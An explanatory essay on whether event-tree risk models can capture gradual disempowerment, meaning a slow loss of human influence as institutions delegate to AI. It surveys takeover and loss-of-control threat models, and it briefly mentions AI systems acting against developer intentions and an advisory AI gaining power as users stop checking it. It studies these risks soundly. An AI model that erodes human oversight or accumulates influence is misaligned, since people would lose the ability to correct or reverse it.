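# Gradual disempowerment, structural AI risk and event-based risk models

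## What event-based risk models need, and what gradual disempowerment means

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for listing the accidents that could happen in a system and estimating how likely and how severe each one is. Engineers developed it for missiles, spacecraft and nuclear reactors, and other hazardous industries now use it too. PRA usually describes an accident as a disturbance of normal operation followed by the success or failure of the safeguards that could prevent harm. A model of this kind is an event-based risk model because it represents risk as sequences of discrete events, each with a probability or frequency.

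Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state by delegating more and more to AI systems over a long period. Each delegation would seem reasonable to whoever made it, and no single disturbance would start the process. Whether an event-based model can describe such a process depends first on what this engineering method requires.

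### Three questions about risk

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave the field its standard definition. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer fills one row of a table, with a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and a measure of the damage *x*. The risk is the whole table:

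R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Each row is a category, so "pipe break" covers breaks of many sizes. The analyst can sort the rows by damage and add up their probabilities, starting with the worst, to get a risk curve, which shows the chance of suffering at least a given amount of damage.

Many people shorten all this to "probability times consequence". The product is useful, and TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page of an engineering textbook, presents it as an expected loss in euros per year. Kaplan and Garrick reject the shorthand because it treats different risks as equal. A one-in-a-million annual chance of losing a billion euros and a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of losing a million both come to a thousand euros a year, but few people would regard them as the same risk.

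They use "probability" to mean a degree of belief, so an analyst can assign one to something that has never happened and will happen at most once. They calibrate degrees of belief with a lottery. Holding a belief at 0.632 means being as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a basket of a thousand. A frequency, by contrast, is the outcome of repeated trials, and anyone who runs the trials can measure it. They argue that probability is needed precisely when data are lacking. In the fuller version of their definition of risk, the analyst also gives a probability distribution over each scenario's frequency, which is wide for a poorly understood scenario.

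They also try to account for scenarios that nobody has thought of by adding a row labelled "other" to the table. They estimate its frequency with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. The evidence is that no such scenario has occurred in all the years of operation. This evidence is of some use for a fleet of similar plants with a long record, but much less where the conditions are new.

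### Trees, barriers and a worked example

The three questions leave open how to find the scenarios and where the probabilities come from. Reactor engineers use two diagrams for the purpose.

An event tree runs forward in time from an initiating event, which is a disturbance of normal operation. The tree forks at each barrier, with one branch for the barrier holding and one for it failing. A barrier is anything meant to stop the sequence, from a relief valve to a human reviewer. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence that ends in a defined outcome, called the end state. For a reactor, the possible end states are safe recovery and core damage, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) glossary entry *Event tree*.

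A fault tree runs the other way, from one failure back to its causes. The analyst writes the failure at the top and joins the causes beneath it with logical gates, using an OR gate where any one cause is enough and an AND gate where several must occur together. Bell Labs devised the technique in 1962 for the American ballistic missile programme, according to the NRC's historian Wellock (2021) in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

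A boiler might have a pressure surge once in ten years on average, or 0.1 times a year. A relief valve should then open, but it sticks shut once in a hundred surges. If it sticks, an operator should hear an alarm and cut the burner, but he fails to do so five times in a hundred. The event tree has three paths.

| Path | Calculation | Times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Valve opens | 0.1 × 0.99 | 0.099 |
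| Valve sticks, operator cuts the burner | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.95 | 0.00095 |
| Valve sticks, operator fails | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 | 0.00005 |

The boiler bursts on the last path, which occurs 0.00005 times a year, or once in 20,000 years. The three frequencies add up to 0.1, the yearly frequency of surges, because every surge follows one of the three paths. Fault trees are used to calculate each barrier's failure probability. If the alarm fails to sound in one case out of a hundred, and the operator hears it but acts too late in another four, an OR gate gives a failure probability of about 0.05.

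The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which established the method, applied it on a very large scale. A team of about 60 people under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent three years and some four million dollars analyzing thousands of possible accident paths. They estimated the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. They could not have got this figure from the operating record, because American commercial reactors of the relevant types had run for only about 200 reactor-years, without melting any fuel. Instead, they calculated it from the failure rates of pumps, pipes and valves and the error rates of operators and maintenance crews. The trees are appealing because they let analysts use the failure records of a system's parts to estimate how likely the whole system is to fail, even if it never has.

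Critics attacked the study's data, its calculations and its comparisons with other risks, and in 1979 the NRC partly rejected it. The NRC later acknowledged that the team had presented the low probabilities in the executive summary with more confidence than the data warranted. The study's reputation recovered after the Three Mile Island accident, also in 1979, because, according to Wellock, the team had identified safety weaknesses that led to the accident. The outside reviewers whose findings prompted the rejection still concluded that event and fault trees were the best tool available for such probabilities if "coupled with an adequate data base" (quoted in *TMI-2 Reports Summary*), a condition that is easy to meet for valves.

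### What the calculation assumes

The boiler sum takes one line, and it rests on six conditions that a reader can easily miss.

An event-based risk model needs a defined normal state, because it treats departures from that state as events. The US Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which regulates offshore drilling, advises analysts in its draft *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures Guide for Offshore Applications* (2016) to first specify normal operation as the expected values of the main physical variables and an envelope around them. An initiating event is a departure from the envelope. On a drilling rig, for example, mud comes back up from the well at a known rate, and when the flow rises by more than a set amount, the crew suspects a kick, an inrush of fluid from the rock. If the expected rate rose gradually over the years and the crew kept adjusting the envelope to match,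 the rise would never register as an event.

The analyst also needs a list of initiating events that leaves out nothing important. Rasmussen's team admitted that they could not prove their list complete, but they had good reason to be confident in it, because a large release of radioactivity requires molten fuel and physicists know what melts fuel. An analyst of institutions has no equivalent knowledge with which to set even rough limits on the list.

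In the standard event tree, each barrier either works or fails. BSEE allows forks with more than two branches but treats two as the usual case. This scheme suits valves fairly well, but people less so. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which calls the practice probabilistic safety assessment, discussed this difficulty in *Attributes of Full Scope Level 1 Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2016). The agency thought the Fukushima accident had shown the need for a fuller analysis of how people behave as an accident unfolds, including organisational factors, but left that analysis out of the document because the subject needed more work.

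The model must also account for dependence between failures, because multiplying 0.01 by 0.05 is valid only if a stuck valve has no effect on whether the operator fails. Suppose that one maintenance crew looks after both the valve and the alarm, and that when it neglects one it tends to neglect the other. If the operator now fails in half of the cases in which the valve has stuck, the boiler bursts 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0005 times a year, ten times as often as before, even though each barrier may look no worse on its own. PRA can handle this, for example by making each system's failure probability conditional on what has already gone wrong, as in BSEE's worked example, but the analyst must know that the dependence exists.

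The dispute over scram, the emergency shutdown of a reactor, showed nuclear engineers how much a risk estimate can depend on whether failures are treated as independent. Around 1969 the consultant E. P. Epler estimated that scram systems would fail about once in a thousand demands, allowing for common causes such as an electrical fire or a shared manufacturing defect like the one that had disabled the scram relays of a reactor in West Germany. General Electric put the odds of a transient without scram at less than one in 400 trillion. Wellock reports that a senior adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, called the company's estimate "nonsense". Multiplying a few small probabilities as if they were independent can easily produce a gap that large, while disagreement about the quality of relays could hardly do so.

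The calculation also has no loops. An event tree branches forward and a fault tree leads from causes up to a failure, but an outcome in either tree cannot change the probabilities used at the start. If the operator misses an alarm this year, the model does not make a surge or a stuck valve more likely next year. BSEE similarly cautions in an appendix that the usual method of estimating failure rates from experience assumes a static underlying process. Analysts do revise the rates from time to time, but they do so outside the tree.

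Lastly, someone has to be able to recognise the end state. For example, an analyst can tell whether a well is shut in or leaking, and whether a reactor core has melted. Although end states come last in the tree, analysts have to define them first because they determine which initiating events belong on the list.

### A broad and a narrow sense

People use "PRA" narrowly to mean event trees and fault trees, with all the conditions just described, and broadly to mean any set of scenarios with likelihoods and consequences. Kaplan and Garrick define it broadly. They mention trees only in passing, as the way the reactor study found its scenarios, and their three questions require neither an initiating event nor a barrier. In a 2025 paper for the Hoover Institution, the engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell likewise defines quantitative risk analysis by the probability and consequences of failure scenarios.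 Working practice lies between the two senses. BSEE builds its guidance around trees but uses simulation where trees give the wrong answer, for instance where heat raises the pressure in a component while weakening its walls.

Much of the dispute over gradual disempowerment depends on which sense of PRA the speaker has in mind. The claim that PRA cannot represent a slow loss of human influence is a serious one if PRA means trees. It is close to false by definition if PRA is meant in the broad sense, because "by 2060 elected governments no longer decide how public money is spent" is a scenario, and anyone willing to bet on it can give it a probability.

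PRA in the broad sense can cover gradual disempowerment, but the broad definition doesn't help an analyst estimate the probability. Rasmussen's team could defend one in 20,000 by pointing to the parts it was calculated from, and critics could attack those parts. An analyst who writes "5 per cent" beside the scenario about public money has met Kaplan and Garrick's definition but has given critics almost nothing to examine. Anyone who maintains that PRA can cover gradual disempowerment therefore still has to name the components and say what record exists of their failures.

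### The vocabulary of a slow process

An ordinary example makes the remaining terms easier to define. Suppose a public agency that pays housing benefit has a backlog of claims. It starts using an AI system to draft decisions, which caseworkers correct and sign. The drafts are good, and after about a year the agency lets the system decide the simpler claims itself, and then most claims. Faster decisions lead to more appeals, which create a second backlog, so the agency has the system decide the first round of appeals too. Each step shortens a queue, and a manager approves each one for reasons an auditor would accept.

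Delegation means handing a task or decision to an AI system, with or without human review. The agency delegates at every stage, including the first, when a caseworker still signs each letter. The stages differ in how important the delegated tasks and decisions are and in how much human review remains.

Human oversight is the practical ability of people to notice, contest, correct and reverse what AI systems do. A caseworker who edits an AI system's draft can do all four. Once appeals are automated, a claimant can still contest a refusal, but the objection goes to the system that issued the refusal, and the staff who might have noticed a pattern of bad decisions no longer read the files. Oversight can weaken in this way even if the agency's rules still give a person the final decision.

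Structural risk arises from incentives and interactions among actors, not from one accident or one misuse. Nobody at the agency has made a mistake or abused the system. The pressure came from the queue, the budget, and perhaps a neighbouring agency that had already cut its waiting times. Firms face harsher pressure. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which developed the concept in its title, firms that keep strict human oversight would probably lose ground to competitors that give it up.

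Gradual disempowerment is the incremental loss of human influence over societal systems as AI replaces human participation in them. Kulveit and colleagues contrast it with the more familiar scenario of an abrupt takeover by AI. People steer an economy or a state partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because the system cannot run without their work. AI could weaken both kinds of influence. The process could end with humanity "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". One benefits office is very far from that outcome, and the step from many such offices to a whole society is a conjecture. The conjecture also depends on uninterrupted technical progress in AI, an assumption that *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, attributes to their proponents.

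An event tree can represent some of what could go wrong at the agency. A faulty software update that rejects thousands of valid claims is an initiating event, the caseworker's check and the appeal are barriers, and families without rent money are a recognisable end state. A competent analyst would also see that automating the appeals makes the second barrier depend on the same software that decides the claims, and would raise the risk estimate. It is harder to represent the agency's loss of the ability to decide claims without the system. This can happen even when every update works as intended, and no one could say exactly when it happened.

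The first response to this difficulty is that trees are the wrong tool, because a slow loss of influence has no accident sequence. Others disagree and would break the process into decisions and thresholds that an analyst could date and treat as events. Analysts could also keep the tree but make barriers such as oversight more likely to fail over time. One school of safety engineering replaces chains of failures with control structures, which describe who can constrain whom and on what information. Feedback models depart further from trees by representing influence as a quantity that rises and falls, possibly with a tipping point beyond which it does not recover. Other modellers would simulate the actors, including their competition, delegation and voting power, and observe the results of their interactions. Disaster and climate researchers already assess hazards that develop over decades,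 such as sea-level rise and desertification. Financial supervisors use stress tests to assess how a bank would fare in a specified crisis, without having to estimate how likely the crisis is.

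## The case that slow loss of human influence has no accident sequence

Kulveit and colleagues give the fullest account of a slow loss of human influence. They were writing about AI and society, not reactor engineering, so anyone using their account to argue against event trees has to work out where the two conflict. Their central claim is that the economy, culture and the state have served people tolerably well because all three have needed human work and thought to function.

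### Why institutions have served people so far

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. About 60 per cent of GDP goes to pay for labour, a share that has hardly moved in a century. Kulveit and colleagues explain why these figures matter with the example of coffee, which a customer can reliably buy because farmers, shippers and baristas earn a living by supplying it and the customer earns money by working. If AI did the work more cheaply, wages would stop being households' main source of income, and firms would have less reason to make what households want. Firms and workers might also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, making replacement more likely. Falling wages might not be an early warning sign, because in a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise as automation begins and collapse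 before it is complete.

In culture, dependence on people has limited the harm a destructive ideology could do. Such an ideology has always needed living believers, and communities that it ruined tended to lose out to others. AI systems that write, recommend and pass on ideas could remove this limit by letting ideas spread without a human community. Kulveit and colleagues see an early case in "Sydney", a volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their articles became training data, and a few lines of prompting can now make other companies' models behave in much the same way. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the actual harm was small.

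States have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI profits with today's rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue. A government that hardly taxes its citizens has less need to listen to them and can buy the loyalty of powerful groups. The analogy is limited because oil states still employ human soldiers and clerks. A state that also automated its army and offices would have no historical precedent.

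Kulveit and colleagues argue that the three systems may not keep each other in check, because influence over one can be used to weaken human influence over another. Tobacco companies, for example, spent their profits on shaping both policy and public attitudes. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. Suppose automation makes households poorer, and the government responds by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Households then depend on the government, which no longer depends on their taxes, so they regain spending power but lose some political power. Owning shares may not protect people for long either. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Millidge, who points out that the English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

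In this account, the loss of human influence could continue even if nobody seized power and every AI system met its own specification. The account does require AI to replace people in nearly every role, and *Why do we need social singularity* criticises it on sociological grounds.

### Accumulation with and without a trigger

Writers on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects, have usually pictured something more sudden than a slow loss of influence. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who treats a catastrophe as a "single decisive event rather than any combination of events that is bad ...". She calls the AI version of this view the decisive hypothesis, in which a system far more capable than any human acts abruptly and humanity does not recover. Her alternative is the accumulative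 hypothesis, in which many smaller AI-related harms weaken institutions over the years until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

She illustrates it with a thought experiment called "the perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. In the scenario, by 2040 automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and convincing fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then brings down power grids on three continents. Already unstable financial markets collapse, and riots break out among people who no longer trust what they are told. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

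An analyst could draw much of this as an event tree. The cyberattack is the initiating event, and the barriers are backup power, financial markets, public order and international cooperation. Suppose that such an attack comes once in twenty years, that each barrier fails one time in ten, and that the failures are independent. Collapse then occurs 0.05 × 0.1⁴ = 0.000005 times a year, or once in 200,000 years. If accumulated damage raises each failure probability to one in two, collapse occurs 0.05 × 0.5⁴, or about 0.003, times a year, which is once in 320 years. The figures are invented, but in this example collapse becomes 625 times as likely without any increase in attacks. The tree leaves out the process that weakens the barriers, which is what Kasirzadeh means by accumulation.

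Kasirzadeh focuses on causes and leaves the probabilistic treatment of existential risk to other work, without rejecting it. She answers the objection that her model is too complex for prediction by saying that researchers could monitor critical thresholds and simulate how the harms interact, but she leaves both tasks to future research.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) contains a flowchart of gradual loss of control in which more capable AI leads to widespread use, AI displaces human labour, and people can no longer afford to meet their basic needs. These steps resemble an accident sequence, but the paper also classifies the risk as non-linear and says it does not come from a single agent or a single defining event. The "event" in the flowchart, the displacement of human labour, is a trend that would take years and might stop halfway,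 so an analyst could not count how often it happens per year the way one counts pressure surges in a boiler.

The scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe needs no cyberattack or other trigger. It could end with a growing economy and regular elections that make little difference to what the state does. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats this as a separate pattern. Most of the paper's pathways start with a hazard, which spreads until intervention and recovery fail. In its account of permanent disempowerment, authority passes to AI systems, people become less able to act for themselves, and finally they lose any realistic means of restoring that ability. Sienicki and Sienicki add that delegation alone doesn't show that this is happening, because people may keep the right to decide and the institutions needed to change course.

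The case against event trees is therefore much weaker for Kasirzadeh's scenario, which has an initiating event, than for Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, which may not have one. An analyst assessing Kasirzadeh's scenario still needs better failure probabilities.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, had already argued that analysts look for the causes of harm too late in the chain of events. Analysts commonly sorted AI risks into accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, in which someone uses it unethically. Both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm and to the one person who could have acted differently, whether a careless engineer or a malicious user. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think that in many situations the risk would have been about the same whatever any one person did. They suggest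 that after an avalanche it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than what set it off.

Their historical example is the railways of 1914, which worked as intended. On one account of the origins of the First World War, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and so helped turn largely defensive decisions into a general war.

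They also discuss the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. An event tree can include the disabled brake but not the career worries and market pressure that led the engineers to disable it, even though these raised the brake's probability of failure to one.

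*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a safety strategy for AI of roughly human-level generality, defines structural risks by a similar test. These harms arise among several people, organisations or AI systems, and correcting one person's conduct, or one system's aims or safeguards, would not have been enough to prevent them. The strategy sets structural risks aside on the grounds that they often require new norms or institutions, which a developer can't easily supply. It concentrates instead on misuse and on systems that knowingly act against their developer's intentions.

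Some researchers dislike these labels. In a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* on the forum LessWrong, Rohin Shah observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To him, "structural" suggests that no person or organisation was in the wrong. This disagreement matters less for PRA than it might seem, because an event tree does not assign blame. Analysts can draw one for a relief valve that sticks through no one's fault, but they would struggle to draw one if no part had failed.

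### Complexity and linear models of risk

Complexity theory, the study of systems with many interacting parts, gives a more general reason to doubt that analysts can work out the risk of a whole system from its parts. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) apply it to AI in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*. They describe feedback loops, as when an algorithm's predictions of house prices influence the prices it later predicts, and cascades, as when a power cut takes down the internet and the loss of the internet causes further power cuts. They also warn that many products now depend on the same few AI models, so one defect can appear in all of them at once. In their view, the EU's AI Act largely ignores such risks because it defines systemic risk in terms of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects.

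Reactor engineers would find much of this familiar. A defect shared by many products can make them fail together, like the manufacturing fault that disabled the West German scram relays, and analysts can include such a common cause once they know about it. A cascade usually begins with a shock, which analysts can treat as an initiating event. Only the feedback loops don't fit the structure of the tree itself.

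In the working paper *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) goes further and argues that risk-based AI regulation rests on three assumptions: that regulators can list the risks in advance, that causes are stable enough for prediction, and that rules act on the system from outside without changing how it behaves. Firms undermine all three by adapting. They split up or relabel a product to escape a "high-risk" category, and the harm reappears where fewer people are looking. Paz thinks better risk models would not solve the problem because the failure is "ontological", meaning that it lies in the nature of the system rather than in gaps in knowledge.

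Paz's argument doesn't support such a strong conclusion. He criticizes sorting AI systems into fixed categories, which is a much cruder exercise than PRA. A regulator who expects firms to dodge a rule can include the dodging among the scenarios. Paz also recommends causal models and simulations, and says he does not want to abandon risk assessment.

### The event tree's assumptions, one by one

These writers describe several features of gradual disempowerment that don't fit an event tree. Analysts could repair some of these mismatches by redefining a term or doing a longer calculation. Others are matters of principle, because repairing them would leave something that is no longer an event tree in any useful sense. It also matters whether a mismatch affects only PRA in the narrow sense of event trees and fault trees, or PRA in the broad sense too.

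Gradual disempowerment happens through normal operation, so it lacks the departure from normal operation that begins an event tree. At the benefits agency, each new delegation soon became standard practice, and managers considered the next one from there. An analyst could define a departure by fixing the baseline, for example by recording the share of appeals that people decide today and treating a fall below half that share as the departure. The mismatch therefore makes the analysis inconvenient rather than impossible, and only for narrow PRA, because a scenario in Kaplan and Garrick's table needs no normal state. However, designers and physicists can say how a reactor ought to run, but nobody has an agreed specification for how much of an economy people ought to run. Kulveit and colleagues list as an unsolved problem how to distinguish AI that usefully extends human abilities from AI that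 displaces human influence. Also, while a burst pipe starts an accident, the fall below half may not cause anything and may only mark how far a process has gone.

A more serious difficulty is that each delegation succeeds. A fault tree calculates risk from the failures of parts, so if every part works as intended, the result is zero. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) draws on normal accident theory, a sociological account of disasters in complex technology, to distinguish isolated failures from harms that arise when parts interact and no specific part has failed. Schim van der Loeff, Bassi and colleagues (2019) give a hypothetical example in *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues*. An AI system predicts that maize yields will fall by 20 per cent within five years in a region that grows a tenth of the world's crop. Growers hoard their stocks, prices jump, and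 people in other countries go hungry, even though the forecast contains no error.

The analyst could widen the definition of failure, so that a delegation counts as failed if staff could no longer take the task back. But one office that can't do without its software may be harmless. The danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe lies in the total of such delegations, which is not a property of any single part of the system. Narrow PRA therefore doesn't fit this scenario even in principle. Broad PRA can still include it, but the analyst loses the best source of evidence for its probability, because a record of delegations that all succeeded can't replace the kind of failure records that exist for pumps and valves.

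Loops are a severe practical problem for trees rather than a mismatch of principle, and most of them affect only narrow PRA. No path in a tree leads back to an earlier fork, but analysts can draw a new tree for each year and let one year's outcomes set the next year's probabilities. The same method works for Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of conditional probabilities that also do not allow loops. However, a tree with three two-way barriers can have eight paths, and twenty years of such trees can have 8²⁰, or about a billion billion. Nobody could examine them all, and a simulation would be far more practical.

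The exception is a loop like the one Kolt and colleagues describe in house prices, where a prediction changes what it predicts. If a government learned that it had a 5 per cent chance of losing control over public spending, it might change its policies, making the estimate out of date. This affects PRA in the broad sense too. An analyst can make the estimate conditional on a particular policy, but then has to estimate separately how people will react.

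Barriers are a problem for event-based models of this loss because people's defences against losing influence are also part of the influence they could lose. These defences include votes, strikes, courts and officials who can refuse an order. In a boiler, by contrast, the relief valve is separate from the wall it protects. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) describes a similar problem for a single user. An AI system that can only give advice gains real power as its own answers lead the user to stop second-guessing it. A check before launch might find that no single answer could do much harm, but that finding could stop being true as the user came to trust the system.

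An event tree can represent a barrier that becomes less reliable, though awkwardly, because the analyst can raise the barrier's failure probability from year to year. The mismatch is fundamental when losing the barrier is itself the harm, because the tree then shrinks to a single fork, "oversight survives" or "oversight does not survive", and no longer explains how the harm comes about. Broad PRA avoids this problem because an analyst can count the lost oversight as damage.

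Finally, the end state has no obvious date. Sienicki and Sienicki define it as a permanent loss of both influence and any realistic way to restore it, possibly amid continued prosperity. Nobody could establish on the day itself that such a loss was permanent, whereas an engineer can establish that a reactor core has melted. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control may decrease too subtly for anyone to notice before people have ceded authority, and calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment even within military AI.

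An analyst can choose a level of influence and a deadline instead, as in the scenario in which, by 2060, elected governments no longer decide how public money is spent. The missing date is then only an inconvenience, but it affects broad PRA as much as narrow, because the analyst needs some measure of influence to fill the damage column in Kaplan and Garrick's table. Forecasters have put numbers on gradual scenarios. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave an additional 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that led to extinction. He placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. Critch could date a gradual process because he followed it to extinction, which is a definite end state. A forecaster who stops at the loss of influence has to specify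 how much influence, over which decisions, and how to measure it.

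## The case for breaking the process into decisions and thresholds

A process can take decades and still consist of decisions that people make on particular days. At the agency that pays housing benefit, a manager signed the instruction that let the AI system decide claims without a caseworker. Other such decisions include dismissing the staff who could take over if a system failed, authorizing a system to spend money, and changing a liability rule. Each decision has a date and a document, and someone could have refused to make it. On this view, gradual disempowerment does have initiating events, and the only difficulty is that they are small and numerous.

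An analyst could draw an event tree for each decision. The initiating event is a proposal to delegate a job to an AI system. The barriers are the people or institutions that might refuse it, such as a manager, a union, an auditor or a court, and the end state is a delegation that stands. The failure is then that nobody refused, even if the AI system does the job perfectly. A fault tree would show no risk in that case, because every part works as intended. The event tree avoids this problem, but the analyst has to decide which delegations someone should have refused.

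The decisions also differ in how hard they are to undo. An agency can restore the requirement for a caseworker's signature with a memo. If it has dismissed its caseworkers, they find other jobs, and the agency may need a year or more to train new ones. A system with authority to spend can sign contracts that still bind the agency after a manager withdraws that authority. A liability rule can have the widest effect. If hospitals had to pay damages whenever a doctor wrongly overrode an AI system, doctors everywhere would have a reason to stop overriding. In a tree, such a rule is a common cause that weakens many barriers at once.

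The dates can mislead, however, because caseworkers may have stopped reading the drafts long before a manager stops requiring their signature. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that routine approval without real scrutiny gives very little protection. They add that an organisation can keep the legal right to switch a system off while having no workable way to manage without it. A document therefore shows when formal authority changed, but practical control may be lost earlier or later. Whether AI companies' decisions actually form such a sequence is an empirical question.

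### Pathways instead of component failures

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) revised the reactor engineers' method for general-purpose AI. The method needed revising because an engineer can estimate a power grid's reliability from its generators, transformers and breakers, but a neural network doesn't divide into parts with known failure rates. Its behaviour can also change with every new release. They compare the task to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

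This approach replaces the failing component with a pathway that starts from an aspect of the AI system. That aspect can be a capability, a body of knowledge or an "affordance" (the access and surroundings that let the system act). A hazard arises from that aspect and passes through intermediate steps until it harms people, institutions or the natural world. Each link must be a discrete change, such as the deployment of a capability or the crossing of a critical threshold. Assessors trace pathways forward from the system, as in an event tree, and backward from the harm, as in a fault tree.

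Assessors must look for harm from an AI system's competence as well as its incompetence. A competence hazard is an AI system "succeeding at something we don't want", and Wisakanto and colleagues expect such hazards to cause the larger harms. The framework can therefore cover successful delegations, such as a benefits system that decides claims so well that the agency lets its caseworkers go.

Assessors estimate the likelihood of a pathway by multiplying conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. They place the result in one of nine likelihood bands, which fall by orders of magnitude from odds between 1:1 and 1:10 to odds longer than one in a trillion. Six severity bands run from marginal harm to global catastrophe, and a table converts each pair of likelihood and severity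 bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. Wisakanto and colleagues also tell assessors to consider how one step affects the next and how often the opportunity for each step arises.

With wide bands, assessors don't have to claim more precision than they have. The estimates still rest on judgement, and Wisakanto and colleagues accept that this judgement becomes more subjective as a pathway moves from the AI system into society. A second team might not arrive at the same figures. But assessors have to write down their evidence and assumptions for every pathway, so a critic can challenge a particular link.

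### Accumulation across many systems

Wisakanto and colleagues allow for slow accumulation. They call the spread of a hazard through society "societal diffusion", and say that some risks thin out as they spread while others build up or concentrate. They describe the spread with "propagation operators", mechanisms that carry a risk from one step to the next. One operator, accrual, covers "small harms adding up to a large harm".

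They illustrate these operators with medical diagnosis. An AI system makes biased diagnoses, and the harm builds up as doctors use it on more patients. Other hospitals adopt similar models, so the same group of patients fares badly at those hospitals too. Medical practice then adapts to rely on the systems, a step they call entrainment, and the health of whole populations suffers. If the diagnoses were accurate, the same mechanisms would describe a series of delegations, in which use spreads, institutions copy each other and people come to depend on the result.

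Naming a mechanism doesn't show how strong it is. Wisakanto and colleagues say that economic models or simulations could sometimes provide an estimate, but they expect assessors to use structured expert judgement for most steps that involve society. Analysts can therefore include an estimate for accumulation in the framework, but they need other methods to produce it.

A larger limitation is that an assessment covers one AI system, whereas gradual disempowerment would involve many systems in many institutions. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that analysing systems one at a time can miss risks that arise when they interact, and they leave correlated failures across systems to future research.

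The summary can hide accumulated risk even within one system. For each group of aspects, it shows the highest risk level among the scenarios, because an average would dilute the worst one. If an assessor writes a hundred independent scenarios of equal severity, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is about one in ten, but the summary shows the level for one in a thousand. A careful reader might notice the problem from a separate table that counts the scenarios in each combination of bands. The assessor could also write up the accumulated risk as its own scenario, if someone thinks to do so.

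### A flowchart and a test of permanence

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Ze Shen Chin reduces each of six risks to a hazard, an event and a consequence. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI with general capabilities, the event is the displacement of human labour, and the consequence is that people lose their autonomy. Chin also rates the risks on seven dimensions:

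| Dimension | What it distinguishes | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Deliberate or not | Unintentional |
| Competency | Harm from capability or from failure | Variable in the discussion, competent in the summary |
| Entity | Humans, AI or both | Variable |
| Polarity | One agent or several | Multi-agent |
| Linearity | Simple causal path or feedback and cascades | Non-linear |
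| Reach | Harm to those involved or to outsiders | Internalised |
| Order | Direct or knock-on effect | Variable in the discussion, first-order in the summary |

The flowchart is most useful for deciding where to intervene. People want capable AI for its benefits, so Chin sees little chance of removing the hazard at the start of the pathway. Most of the work would come later, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can meet their basic needs. Chin assigns no probabilities. Chin also recommends analysing non-linear risks with a method that examines control rather than chains of failure, which makes the flowchart weaker evidence that event-based models suit gradual disempowerment.

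Chin draws a historical parallel with the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when one large sell order set off selling by high-frequency trading algorithms. American share indices lost almost a trillion dollars in value and rebounded within half an hour. The market had taken years to adopt automated trading, so the crash is good evidence that slow adoption can create the conditions for a sudden event. However, it is a poor guide to the loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because that loss needs no trigger and may not be followed by a recovery.

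Sienicki and Sienicki are more demanding about the end of the pathway. They want separate evidence for each transition, from the transfer of authority to the loss of any realistic means of recovery. They also distinguish having little influence now from having little chance of regaining it. An analyst who can show only that influence was not recovered by a given date should report that, and not that recovery is impossible.

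This advice gives event-based modellers a more practical end state. An auditor could establish, for example, that an agency had tried to resume deciding claims by hand and had not succeeded after two years. A model could use that outcome as long as the analyst doesn't relabel it as permanent loss.

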